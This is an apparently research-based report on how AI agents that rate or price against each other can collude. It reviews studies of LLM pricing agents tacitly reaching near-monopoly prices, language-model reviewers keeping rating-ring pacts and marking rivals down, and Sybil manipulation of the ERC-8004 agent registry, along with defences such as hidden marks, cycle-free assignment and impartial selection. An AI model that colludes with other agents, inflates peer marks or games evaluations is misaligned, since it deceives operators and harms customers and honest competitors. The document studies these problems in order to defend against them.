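Airbnb, a short-term rental site, tested something close to blind feedback. According to *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021), the site had previously shown each review as soon as the host or guest submitted it. In a test that began in May 2014, it hid reviews until both had written one or 14 days had passed. It adopted this simultaneous reveal for everyone that July.

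Holtz and Fradkin (2020) report in *Tit for Tat?* that reviews containing negative text became 12% more common from guests and 17% more common from hosts. One-star ratings from guests became 31% less common, as one would expect if some had been revenge for a bad review. People also wrote more reviews, apparently out of curiosity about what the other side had written.

The average rating from guests fell by only 0.25%, which would lower an average of 4.80 stars to 4.79. Either retaliation caused little of the inflation on Airbnb, or hiding the reviews removed little of the inflation that retaliation caused. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018) confirm in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* that retaliation decreased, but they find no sign that the better information helped guests avoid bad listings. Fradkin's later summary, *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, adds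 that even large samples showed no effect on market outcomes.

Lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. In another experiment described in that summary, Airbnb offered coupons to guests who had not yet written a review. The resulting reviews were more negative than ordinary ones but less closely related to the quality of the listing. An operator whose agents give lower marks after a reform should therefore compare some of those marks with ground truth before calling the reform a success.

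Ratings can also rise without any exchange of favours. On Upwork, a site for freelance work, clients' ratings of freelancers rose steadily from 2005, and 80.7% of them were between 4.75 and 5 stars by 2014. Holtz and Fradkin attribute the rise to clients' reluctance to harm a freelancer's career, which resembles peer protection more than reciprocity. Private feedback, which affected freelancers' prospects less, didn't rise in the same way. Simultaneous reveal would not have helped much, since these clients were not afraid of retaliation.

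Revealing both reviews at the same time also protects a rater from retaliation only until the reviews appear. That may be enough for a guest who never returns, but two agents that review each other every day can retaliate in the next round of reviews. In a fixed group, the marks would therefore have to stay hidden for longer.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Economists have studied tacit collusion between AI agents mainly in markets. In a Bertrand game, firms repeatedly set prices and customers tend to buy from the cheaper ones. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the monopoly price is the higher price that a single owner of all the firms would choose. An honest low mark is roughly like a price cut, because it benefits the agent that makes it but breaks up an arrangement that benefits the whole group.

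Much of this research began with a 2020 article by Calvano and colleagues in the *American Economic Review*. Their sellers were programs that used Q-learning to learn by trial and error how much each action tends to earn. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (Schildknecht, 2026) reproduced their results with new code. The programs captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist would make over competing firms. When one cut its price, the other responded with a price war, and then both returned to high prices.

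Q-learning programs need long training in a particular market before they can do this. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would do the same without that training. Two GPT-4 agents, each told to set prices for one firm and maximise its long-run profit, played for 300 rounds. Each could see both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and they weren't told that the competitor was an AI.

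Fish and colleagues ran the game 21 times with each of two prompts. One prompt warned against actions that "undermine profitability", while the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts. With the warning about profitability, they rose further and total profits came close to the monopoly level.

The agents' notes suggested concern about price wars. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound finished games, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent set the next price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by an average of 0.039. The effect is small, since a monopolist would charge 0.92 above cost, but it shows that the concern influenced prices.

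In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the game with GPT-5.2, using the prompt that had led to the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92. Profits were only 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

Anthropic ran a Bertrand game with three to eight agents that had identical costs. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public price list to match each other's prices to the penny. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, because competing sellers with identical costs would also end up charging the same price. The gap between the agents' price and the competitive one matters,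 but Anthropic doesn't report it.

### What makes collusion weaker

Keppo and colleagues tested how well collusion persists when sellers differ. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and some were instructed to pursue only immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on past prices | 7% |
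| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One large model, one smaller model | 21% |

Impatience and poor information both weakened collusion, as the theory predicts. The number of sellers had a less regular effect: three sellers charged higher prices than two did, but with five there was almost no collusion.

Patience does not always matter in practice. When Fish and colleagues told their agents that early profit is always better than later profit, the average price barely fell, from 1.689 to 1.685. That instruction was milder than telling an agent to ignore the future, and mentioning the future may have drawn the agents' attention to it. They wrote more about price wars with this prompt than without it.

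Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put cheap models from four companies into markets of four sellers and ran 20 games for each of 11 combinations. Lee's index is 0 when the sellers earn competitive profits and 1 when they earn monopoly profits. Markets of four Claude agents averaged 0.79, compared with 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The GPT agents' prices mostly drifted so high that customers stopped buying, so their negative score doesn't reflect fierce competition.

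Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 overall and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A market of two Gemini and two Claude agents reached 0.92, more than either model reached alone, while a market with one agent of each kind averaged only 0.02.

Lee's results also cast doubt on the idea that fear of retaliation holds prices up, because the agents' pricing looks more like a shared habit than a calculated threat. Every Gemini agent opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude agent at exactly 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped. After that, when a competitor undercut a Gemini or Claude agent, the agent lowered its own price only about one time in five. In four of the 20 all-Gemini games, prices settled at the opening price of 3.00, and each firm earned less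 than half of what it would have earned by competing. The agents still described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Collusion is not inevitable, either. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, prove that prices converge to the competitive level when sellers use a standard statistical method that takes competitors' prices into account. Their result allows for random changes in demand, which much of the theory leaves out. But it applies to programs that keep experimenting with prices, and many of Lee's language models stopped experimenting.

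*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to prevent collusion in a market where pairs of agents chose how much to produce, with 90 games under each condition. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in half of the games. A written ban in the prompt brought no reliable improvement, but a separate system that monitored the market and applied published penalties cut severe collusion to 5.6% of games.

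*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports somewhat better results from a warning alone. Garra tested DeepSeek-V3.1 with the prompt that had produced the highest prices for Fish and colleagues. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the agents averaged 0.57. Warning them that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 0.24, and deducting damages from their profits reduced it to 0.08. Adding a third seller that set random prices near the competitive level lowered the index to −0.37. These figures are rough because each condition had only seven games, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also found that penalties worked better than words.

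### From prices to ratings

None of these agents rated any work, so the idea that agents reviewing each other would settle on high marks, as sellers settle on high prices, is an inference from pricing. It might not hold, for several reasons.

A price cut is public and exact, but partners can disagree about what a piece of work deserves. An understanding that everyone always gets full marks is easy for its members to enforce, because any lower mark breaks it, but it is also easy for the operator to notice. A more discreet understanding, such as adding 10 points to the deserved mark, is harder to enforce. If B gives A's report 75, A has to work out whether B added 10 points to an honest 65 or gave an honest 75 with no favour. If A wrongly concludes that B gave no favour, the exchange could end even though both had kept to it.

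Sellers also see from their profits every round whether high prices are profitable. A reviewer may never learn whether its generosity affected the mark it got back, especially if several agents review each report. The pricing agents were also told to maximise profit, whereas reviewers are usually told to be accurate. Reviewers would exchange favours only if they prioritised their own marks over that instruction. Training that rewards high marks could produce such reviewers, but the pricing experiments don't show that it does.

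Inflation is more likely when reviewers start out lenient. Lee's sellers ended up with high prices partly because they started with high prices, and LLM judges often start with high marks. GPT-5-mini, for example, almost never gave a chief executive the lowest mark. Because lenient reviewers already give high marks, they don't have to arrive at them together and need only a reason to continue.

The evidence from eBay and Airbnb is about ratings by people. It supports the claims that people retaliate when they can see who criticised them, and that hiding this makes them more candid. Four conclusions about language models rest only on market games: they can start colluding without exchanging messages, a private channel lets them agree quickly, hidden information weakens collusion, and a written ban is not enough to prevent it.

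Reciprocity could be tested directly with fairly modest resources. Pairs of agents could review each other's answers to questions with known solutions for 50 rounds, earning points for the marks they receive. The experimenter could vary whether agents see each other's marks and whether they are told when they reach the last round. Leniency and family preference should not depend on either condition. If marks fell in an announced last round, or if agents that received a low mark gave a lower one in the next round for equally good work, that would be good evidence of reciprocity.

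### Would copies of one model cooperate more easily?

Copies of one model may collude more readily, because each can predict the others. If two copies rating each other always make the same choice, they will either both inflate or both be honest, and inflating gives both higher marks. An agent that reasoned this way would inflate even if it never met its partner again.

Anthropic's agents did not cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though they could communicate. Because they were similar, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. In the rating game, defecting means reviewing honestly, so the equivalent result would be that all the agents stop inflating marks at once, which would be good for the operator. Anthropic describes its experiment only briefly and gives no figures.

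The pricing studies don't consistently show that copies of the same model collude more, either. Four copies of Claude colluded strongly, but four copies of GPT did not. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairs of agents from different companies colluded about as much as pairs running on the same model. Wu and Zeevi mention recent theoretical work by Cao and Hu in which sellers sharing one AI model do reach high prices, because the model makes their prices move together.

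The more reliable effect of using copies as reviewers is that either all of them inflate or none do. Suppose a model inflates its marks in 30% of situations. Five independent reviewers with that rate would all inflate together in only about 0.2% of cases (0.3⁵). Five copies that always act alike would do so in 30% of cases, with no honest review to expose them. But testing one copy would show what the whole group does in that situation.

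### Hiding marks and changing partners

Hiding marks and changing partners work better together than separately. Suppose an agent notices an honest review with probability *d* and never suspects one wrongly. The threat of retaliation then shrinks in proportion, and inflation can last only if

*c* ≤ (*b* − *c*)δ*qd* / (1 − δ)

With the earlier values (*b* = 3, *c* = 1, δ = 0.9), *qd* must be at least 5.6% for the exchange to last. Random pairing in a pool of six gives *q* = 20%, which is not low enough to stop the exchange when marks are visible. If agents see only averages and so notice an honest review one time in four, *qd* falls to 5% and the exchange fails. A pool of six is much more practical than a pool of twenty, particularly when few agents have the skills to review a given piece of work.

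To keep *d* low, an operator should permanently hide the reviewer's name and individual marks from the author, as eBay does with its detailed ratings, and not just until both reviews are in. The operator can still see everything. Authors need to know what was wrong with their work, so it makes sense to pass on the criticisms without the marks, ideally reworded to hide who wrote them. Agents shouldn't have private channels between them, because a reviewer could use one to tell the author what mark it gave.

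One-way reviewing prevents direct exchanges of high marks. If A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A, B can't repay A with a mark. The three could still benefit from a general understanding that everyone marks generously, but an agent that received a low mark could retaliate only by giving a low mark to the third agent, which might then give one to the original reviewer.

All these measures work by making retaliation harder. Hiding the marks and changing partners will make little difference if reviewers give high marks out of habit, much as Lee's agents kept prices high after they had mostly stopped responding to price cuts.

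## Rating rings and false identities

Members of a rating ring agree to favour each other. They can get round hidden marks by telling each other which work is theirs and what marks they gave. One party that controls many false (Sybil) identities can achieve the same effect alone.

Members of a rating ring have to find each other, share the gains and trust that nobody will break the agreement or report it. Someone who owns twenty false accounts, known as Sybil identities, has none of these problems and can expand to 2,000 by opening more. Checking that every account belongs to a different person stops Sybil identities but not rings, because a ring's members are different people.

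The distinction between a ring and a set of false identities is less clear for AI agents because they are easy to copy. An operator can start twenty copies of an agent, each with its own account, memory and task. Each copy chooses its own marks and could refuse to favour the others, so the copies look like a possible ring. But they also look like Sybil identities, because one party started them all and can direct them with one instruction. An agent that can start sub-agents, as METR's analysis agents did, could even create reviewers for its own work without any person deciding to.

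Who controls the raters and who gains from their ratings therefore matter more than how many raters there are. An operator that records which agent started which can treat an agent and its sub-agents as a single rater, but an open registry, where anyone can add an account, has no such record.

### How conference rings used bidding

At computer-science conferences, many people who submit papers also review other people's. Researchers began to warn publicly about collusion rings at these conferences in 2020 and 2021. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* that ring members hide their conflicts of interest and ask to review each other's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. They then write positive reviews and push for acceptance.

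Asking to review a paper is a normal part of the process, called bidding. Reviewers know best which papers they can judge, so conferences give their bids a lot of weight. Jecmen and colleagues use a formula based on the one from NeurIPS 2016, a large machine-learning conference:

score = ½ × (text similarity) × 2 if the reviewer bid on the paper, or × 1 if not

Text similarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the paper resembles the reviewer's own past work. A ring member with a similarity of 0.4 who bids scores 0.40, higher than the 0.35 of an expert with a similarity of 0.7 who doesn't bid. The conference chooses the assignment with the highest total score, so the ring member has a good chance of getting the paper.

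Operators of AI agents create a similar opportunity for collusion if they let agents choose what to review, for example by claiming items from a shared queue.

### The chance of meeting an ally

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated 6,660 conferences to calculate how much a ring can gain with and without bidding. Every participant both writes and reviews papers. Four reviewers score each paper, and the conference accepts the 27% with the highest average scores. Honest reviewers report the quality they see, with some noise, while ring members give their allies' papers the top score.

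Let *A* be the number of reviewers in the pool, *R* the number who review each paper, and *m* the number of the author's allies in the pool. The exposure index is

*E* = *Rm* / (*A* − 1)

If the conference assigns reviewers at random, *E* is the average number of allies among a paper's reviewers. Li and colleagues call a paper "hit" if it gets at least one ally, and they prove that

1 − e^(−*E*) ≤ P(hit) ≤ *E*

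The upper bound holds because the average counts a paper with two allies twice, while P(hit) counts it once. For the lower bound, if the reviewers are chosen one at a time, the first is an outsider with probability 1 − *m*/(*A* − 1). Each outsider chosen leaves fewer outsiders, so the next reviewer is slightly less likely to be one. The chance that all *R* are outsiders is therefore at most [1 − *m*/(*A* − 1)]^*R*, which is at most e^(−*E*).

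In a pool of 10,000, each member of a ring of 20 has 19 allies, so *E* = 4 × 19 / 9,999 = 0.0076. The two bounds are nearly equal here, and about 0.8% of the ring's papers are assigned to an ally. A larger pool would reduce this share further.

Random assignment protects a small group of agents much less. Anthropic's search for security flaws used 45 agents. If five of them had formed a ring and three random reviewers had checked each finding, *E* would have been 3 × 4 / 44 = 0.27 for a ring member's finding. The exact chance that at least one of its reviewers was an ally would have been 25%.

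Bidding removes the protection of a large pool. Suppose the conference grants each ally's bid with probability π, independently, before it fills the remaining places at random. All *m* bids fail with probability (1 − π)^*m*, so

P(hit) ≥ 1 − (1 − π)^*m*

This formula doesn't depend on the size of the pool. If the conference grants 10% of allies' bids, a ring of 20 gets an ally assigned to at least 1 − 0.9^19 = 86.5% of its papers, whether the pool has 100 reviewers or 10,000. The simulation gave 86.8%. The table shows the results for a pool of 10,000.

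| Ring | Assignment | Papers that meet an ally | Papers accepted because of the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members | Random | 0.2% | 0.055% |
| 5 members | 10% of allies' bids granted | 34.5% | 11.2% |
| 5 members | 30% granted | at least 76% | 29.2% |
| 20 members | Random | 0.8% | 0.243% |
| 20 members | 10% granted | 86.8% | 42.7% |
| 20 members | 30% granted | at least 99.9% | 71.0% |

The last column is lower because a top score changes the decision only for papers near the cutoff. The 10% and 30% are assumed. The simulation also grants allies' bids before considering anyone else's, whereas a real conference weighs them against expertise and honest bids.

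A ring can be hard to notice because it does little damage to the scores as a whole. In the simulation, each 1% of reviews that favoured an ally changed 4.4% of the list of accepted papers, but the correlation between scores and quality fell by only 0.002. An operator who finds a strong correlation between ratings and ground truth therefore can't rule out a ring.

Rings also give agents a reason to form larger rings. When rings of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 competed in one pool, members of the three smallest rings ended up worse off than if nobody had colluded, and the ring of 20 gained the most.

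### Language models in a ring

Li and colleagues then let language models make the decisions. Each game had fifty agents, including two rings of five, and ran for ten rounds. All the agents in a game used the same model, either DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Qwen3.7-Flash. The prompt gave each reviewer the paper's honest score and two permitted alternatives, marking a rival's paper two levels lower or giving an ally's paper the top score. It also included a warning that 1% of dishonest reviews would lead to an audit and a two-round suspension.

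Ring members nearly always kept their pacts. DeepSeek agents gave their allies the top score 88 to 100% of the time, and Qwen agents 83 to 100%. The prompt told the agents that they belonged to an alliance and offered them the dishonest score, so this shows that the models will carry out an agreement but not that they would think of one. When DeepSeek agents could choose their own allies, they accepted only 20% of proposals, ended up with about two allies each, and kept 69 to 93% of their pacts.

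Ring members also marked outsiders down much more often than other reviewers did. Some of this is rational. Suppose an agent gets a rival's paper rejected, and the freed place goes at random to one of 50 rejected papers. An agent with one paper among the 50 has a 1 in 50 chance of benefiting. If it belongs to a ring of five, each with one paper among the 50, and counts all the members' papers as its own, the chance is 5 in 50, for the same risk of an audit.

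To remove this motive, Li and colleagues told ring members in some games to count only their own papers. The table shows how often reviewers marked a rival down when they had the chance, in games where every agent could submit three papers per round.

| Model | Outside the rings | Ring members, counting all the ring's papers | Ring members, counting only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12% | 75% | 39% |
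| Qwen3.7-Flash | 13% | 30% | 26% |

With the changed goal, 44% of the gap between members and outsiders remained for DeepSeek and 71% for Qwen. A simple program that only maximised its own acceptances showed no such gap, marking rivals down 14% of the time inside a ring and 17% outside. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to language models' bias in favour of their own group.

The wording of the prompt is another possible cause. A model that reads about an "informal alliance" of researchers may conclude that it is supposed to cheat. Li and colleagues leave tests of other wordings to future work. Whatever the cause, an operator has good reason not to tell reviewers which agents are on their team.

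The pacts didn't clearly lower the quality of the accepted papers, though they left authors whose papers lost their places worse off. When DeepSeek agents could favour allies but not mark rivals down, the total quality of accepted papers changed by 0.0% under one submission rule and −3.2% under another, both within the margin of error.

### Caps and cycle-free assignment

*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (2020) proposes that conferences still use reviewers' bids to assign papers, but add enough randomness to cap each reviewer's chance of getting any particular paper.

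The formula for bidding gives an idea of how low the cap needs to be. To keep the hit rate below *x*, the chance of granting an ally's bid must satisfy

π ≤ 1 − (1 − *x*)^(1/*m*)

For a hit rate of 10%, the cap is 2.6% for a ring of five and 0.55% for a ring of 20. If a paper needs four reviewers and each eligible person can have at most a 0.55% chance of getting it, at least 4 / 0.0055, or about 730, people must be eligible. Few specialist papers have that many qualified reviewers. In a group of 45 agents with three reviewers for each piece of work, the cap can't go below 3/44, or 6.8%, and at that level the assignment is purely random.

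Caps therefore suit large pools of interchangeable reviewers, but they don't identify anyone who is cheating. Jecmen and colleagues point out that caps also make the average review worse, because they discard some of the information reviewers give about their interests.

Another approach is to avoid assigning reviews in cycles, where A reviews B's paper, B reviews C's and C reviews A's. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) proves that, in some realistic settings, an assignment without short cycles always exists, and gives a fast method that finds good ones in practice. In 2021, the AI conference AAAI banned the shortest cycles, in which two authors review each other. But agents that work together every day can spread a cycle over several days. If A reviews B on Monday and B reviews A on Tuesday, neither day's assignment contains a cycle. An operator would have to check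 for cycles across many rounds, and a ring with enough members could still benefit by passing favours in one direction around the ring.

Dropping the highest and lowest scores before averaging is a simpler defense against rating rings. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, this removed 31% of a ring's advantage in pools of 50. It works best when a paper has only one ally among its reviewers, since a second ally's high score stays in the average.

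### Finding the members

Jecmen and colleagues tested whether a conference could detect a ring from reviewers' bids. They used bids from a real conference with 596 reviewers and a partly synthetic dataset with 2,483, assumed all the reviewers were honest, and added rings of their own. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the best algorithm's list of suspects overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average (the number of people on both lists divided by the number on either). At that overlap, a list of ten suspects would include about five colluders and five innocent reviewers.

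Such mistakes are likely because honest specialists in a small field also tend to bid on each other's papers. No algorithm detected the rings that bid less heavily, and their members still reviewed up to 30% of their allies' papers in one dataset and 24% in the other. Under random assignment, members of a ring of ten would review only about 4.5% and 1.1% of them in pools of those sizes.

Detection also did little to reduce the harm from collusion in the simulation by Li and colleagues. In one version, 100 agents chose their own allies, and a detector had a 30% chance of catching any pair that gave each other top scores twice within five rounds. Each agent still allied with about half the pool, and the total quality of accepted papers fell by 35%, compared with 40% without the detector. Limiting each agent to five allies reduced the loss to 0.6%. Li and colleagues based that limit on research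 into how many close relationships a person can maintain, but software can keep a list of allies of any length.

Operators of AI agents can often read the agents' instructions and messages, which are better evidence than bids. The bidding experiments are more relevant to markets where agents belong to different owners and no one can see all the instructions and messages.

### Ratings in an open registry

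ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are public records that many computers maintain jointly. It is meant to help agents decide whether to deal with others they don't know. The first registry opened on Ethereum in January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base until 13 May 2026. They found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings.

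The contract, the blockchain program that accepts ratings, lets any account rate an agent except those of the agent's registered owner and any operators the owner has authorised. An owner can get round this by sending a little money to a new account and rating the agent from there. The rater doesn't have to show it has used the agent's services, and at least 98.7% of the ratings on each chain came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

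The contract also accepts almost any number as a rating, which makes a simple average very easy to manipulate. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *a*, a single new rating of

(*n* + 1)*t* − *na*

moves the mean to any target *t*. For an agent with four ratings that average 70, one rating of 170 raises the mean to 90. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its mean to zero.

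Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would stop such extreme values, but it wouldn't prevent manipulation. The agent in the example would then need eight perfect ratings to reach 90. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent on each chain needed only one. A false rating costs only the blockchain's transaction fee, which was well under a cent on two of the three chains:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
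|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Raters flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of a false rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The fourth row shows the share of rated agents that would have no ratings left after removing those from flagged accounts. On Base, that share is more than five in six.

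Most of these raters may not be agents. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David) found that ratings on Ethereum came mainly from ordinary accounts, that registered agents rarely rated each other, and that about 95% of registered agents were inactive. An unregistered agent can use an ordinary account, so this doesn't prove that people wrote the ratings. Still, these findings make the registries better evidence of how easily someone can fake an agent's reputation than of how agents judge their peers.

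### How the flags were set

The percentages of flagged raters depend on a single test. Every new account on a blockchain needs currency to pay transaction fees, so Xiong and colleagues looked up which account had first sent money to each rater. They then looked up that account's first funder, and so on. If several raters led back to the same source, on one chain or across several, the researchers flagged those raters as coordinated.

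Shared funding is reasonable evidence of Sybil identities, but not proof. Two strangers could share a first funder because they both withdrew their first currency from the same exchange. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but this would not exclude an exchange's ordinary accounts. The test can also miss a ring whose members each use their own money. The true share of dishonest raters could therefore be lower or higher than the share flagged.

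Some groups behaved in ways that make coordination much more certain. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through the same contract. Each account gave a perfect score to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts were never active again. On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 accounts that wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total. The chain has only 76 raters, so the 59.2% of raters is just 45 accounts, and the share of ratings is a better guide than the share of raters.

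Coordinated ratings don't always inflate scores. The large group on BNB Smart Chain gave a modest score of 70 in 73% of its ratings. Among agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones raised the median agent's score by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. It lowered the score only on Ethereum, by 11 points. Some of these groups may be automated services that test agents from many accounts, or projects trying to make the registry look busy.

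Inflation on Ethereum was worst among the agents that customers would be most likely to choose, those with a valid registration and a service to offer. Xiong and colleagues found flagged ratings for 81% of these agents. Among those that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings had raised the median score by 15.9 points.

Asking raters for evidence doesn't help unless someone checks it. On Base, 92.6% of ratings with a claimed proof of payment came from flagged accounts, the same share as among ratings with no evidence, because the registry doesn't compare the claims with actual payments. Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting only ratings tied to a verified payment or task, using medians instead of means, and limiting the influence of each source of funds instead of each account.

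### Ratings that follow payments

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) infer trust from payments instead of written ratings. They collected 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, that buyers made through x402, a system for automatic payments between programs. Their method rates a new provider for a specific buyer by tracing payment links from providers the buyer already uses, through those providers' other customers, to the new provider.

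For example, a buyer has paid $4 to provider P. Two other customers of P have also paid a new provider, N. One paid $8 to each, and the other paid $1 to each. Anduin has three ways of turning this into a score for N:

- The strict version never lets the score exceed what the buyer has spent, so N gets 4.
- The summed version compares the buyer with each customer separately. The first customer contributes 4 and the second 1, so N gets 5.
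- The amplified version multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of customers who used both providers, which allows up to 8. N gets 8.

Suppose N is a fraud and both customers are Sybil identities run by its owner. Their payments to N cost the owner almost nothing, because the money moves between the owner's accounts, but the owner loses the money they pay to P. Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three versions, N's score can't exceed the total that the false customers have paid to honest providers. A thousand false customers who together pay honest providers $10 can raise the score to at most 10, the same as one who pays $10.

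The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't control any provider the buyer already uses. A ring that includes P breaks this assumption, because the false customers can pay P and get their money back from it.

Ramji and colleagues tested the method on 813 buyers who later paid a provider that was new to them. They measured how often each method had ranked that provider first, and calculated what it would cost to put a false provider in first place, or in the top 25, for all 813 buyers.

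| Ranking by | Buyer's next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of customers shared with the buyer's providers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, strict | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified version predicts about as well as counting shared customers and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total. But an attacker can spend less by choosing its targets. First place for the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, would cost only $291 with the amplified version and $1.86 with counting shared customers.

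These predictions are about which provider a buyer chose, not whether the provider did good work. If many buyers run on similar models and miss the same flaws, they will keep paying for the same poor service, and its score will rise without any fraud.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses a related method to limit losses. Each agent trusts certain others up to a fixed amount of money. A payment can go ahead only if a chain of trust with enough unused capacity connects the buyer to the seller. The system then reserves that capacity until the buyer gives feedback. Positive feedback frees the capacity and adds direct trust between the two, while negative feedback destroys the reserved capacity.

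If two honest agents each trust an attacker's accounts up to $10, and no other honest agent trusts them, honest agents can have at most $20 at risk with the attacker at any one time. Creating more accounts doesn't change this, since every payment to them must still pass through one of those two trust links. When Zhang and colleagues added 10,000 false identities, the limit stayed the same. A system that trusted sellers in proportion to their positive ratings would have put 10,000 times as much at risk.

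The limit caps losses at any one moment but not over time. If a buyer doesn't notice bad work before the deadline for feedback, the system frees the capacity and the seller can cheat again. AgentValve therefore depends on buyers' ability to judge what they receive.

### What newcomers pay

An honest newcomer and an attacker's latest false identity look the same because neither has a history, so any rule that restricts false identities tends to restrict newcomers too.

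Anduin can't rate anything for a buyer that has never paid anyone, and a new provider has no score until a customer with some connection to the buyer has used it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a list of approved providers. But someone has to choose those providers, which is what an open market was supposed to avoid.

AgentValve charges new providers an entry fee. A provider can pay a nonrefundable $20, say, and one of a few pre-approved agents will then trust it for up to $20. An attacker that pays the fee and then steals $20 gains nothing, but it can profit if buyers don't notice the theft and the $20 of trust becomes available again. An honest provider can earn more trust through positive feedback. New buyers don't pay the fee, because they can make their first purchase through a pre-approved agent.

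Even established agents would often be unable to trade. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 accounts from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments between them. For 44 of these, the network didn't have enough trust between buyer and seller by any route. Fifty payments went through under the loosest reported limits on the length and number of routes, and only 13 under the tightest. Nearly all payments succeeded in denser artificial networks with loose limits, so the success rate may improve as more agents trade with each other. Approving a common payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21. The median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent, so the check would often cost several times as much as the service.

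## Selection rules that remove the gain from marking rivals down

Rating rings mostly push marks up, but a rater can also gain by pushing them down. If an operator accepts only the best two of six reports, and the authors rate each other, a rater that honestly gives a rival a high mark may lose its own place. A low mark for a good rival inflates the rater's own standing, even though it makes the ratings look strict.

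People mark rivals down when they gain from it. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) describes several experiments. In one, employees gave lower marks to coworkers who were eligible for the same promotion, and tended to inflate the marks of those who were not. In a laboratory art competition, participants marked direct competitors down when the winners had to share a prize, but not when any number of people could win the same prize.

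The language models in Li and colleagues' conference games also marked rivals down, even outside the collusion rings, although the prompt had offered them the option. In the simulations with simple programs, marking rivals down lowered the correlation between scores and quality by 0.20, while collusion barely changed it. Reviewers also marked rivals down much more often when more was at stake, 61% of the time when authors with higher past scores could submit more papers, compared with 10% when everyone could submit the same number.

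### Impartial rules

A selection rule turns the agents' reports about each other into a set of winners, sometimes with the help of a lottery. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) defines a rule as impartial if an agent's probability of selection does not depend on the scores it gives to others. In symbols, let *r*ᵢ be agent *i*'s report and *r*₋ᵢ the reports of everyone else. The rule is impartial if, for every agent *i*, every *r*₋ᵢ and any two reports *r*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ′,

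P(*i* wins | *r*ᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ) = P(*i* wins | *r*ᵢ′, *r*₋ᵢ)

Ignoring self-ratings, as Margalit and colleagues did when ranking twelve models, is not enough to make a rule impartial. Suppose six agents accurately mark each other's reports but not their own, and the two with the highest averages win.

| Agent | Average if all are honest | Average if C gives B only 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 |
| B | 80 | 76 |
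| C | 78 | 78 |
| D | 60 | 60 |
| E | 50 | 50 |
| F | 40 | 40 |

If everyone marks honestly, A and B win. But C can take second place by giving B a false mark of 60, which lowers B's average to (4 × 80 + 60) / 5 = 76.

A partition rule prevents this by splitting the agents into groups and choosing each group's winners using only marks from outside the group. Suppose the groups are {A, C, E} and {B, D, F}, with one winner from each. C can win only in the first group, where its own marks don't count, so its marks can't help it win. C can still harm B by giving it a zero, which lowers B's average from A, C and E to 53.3 and makes D the winner instead.

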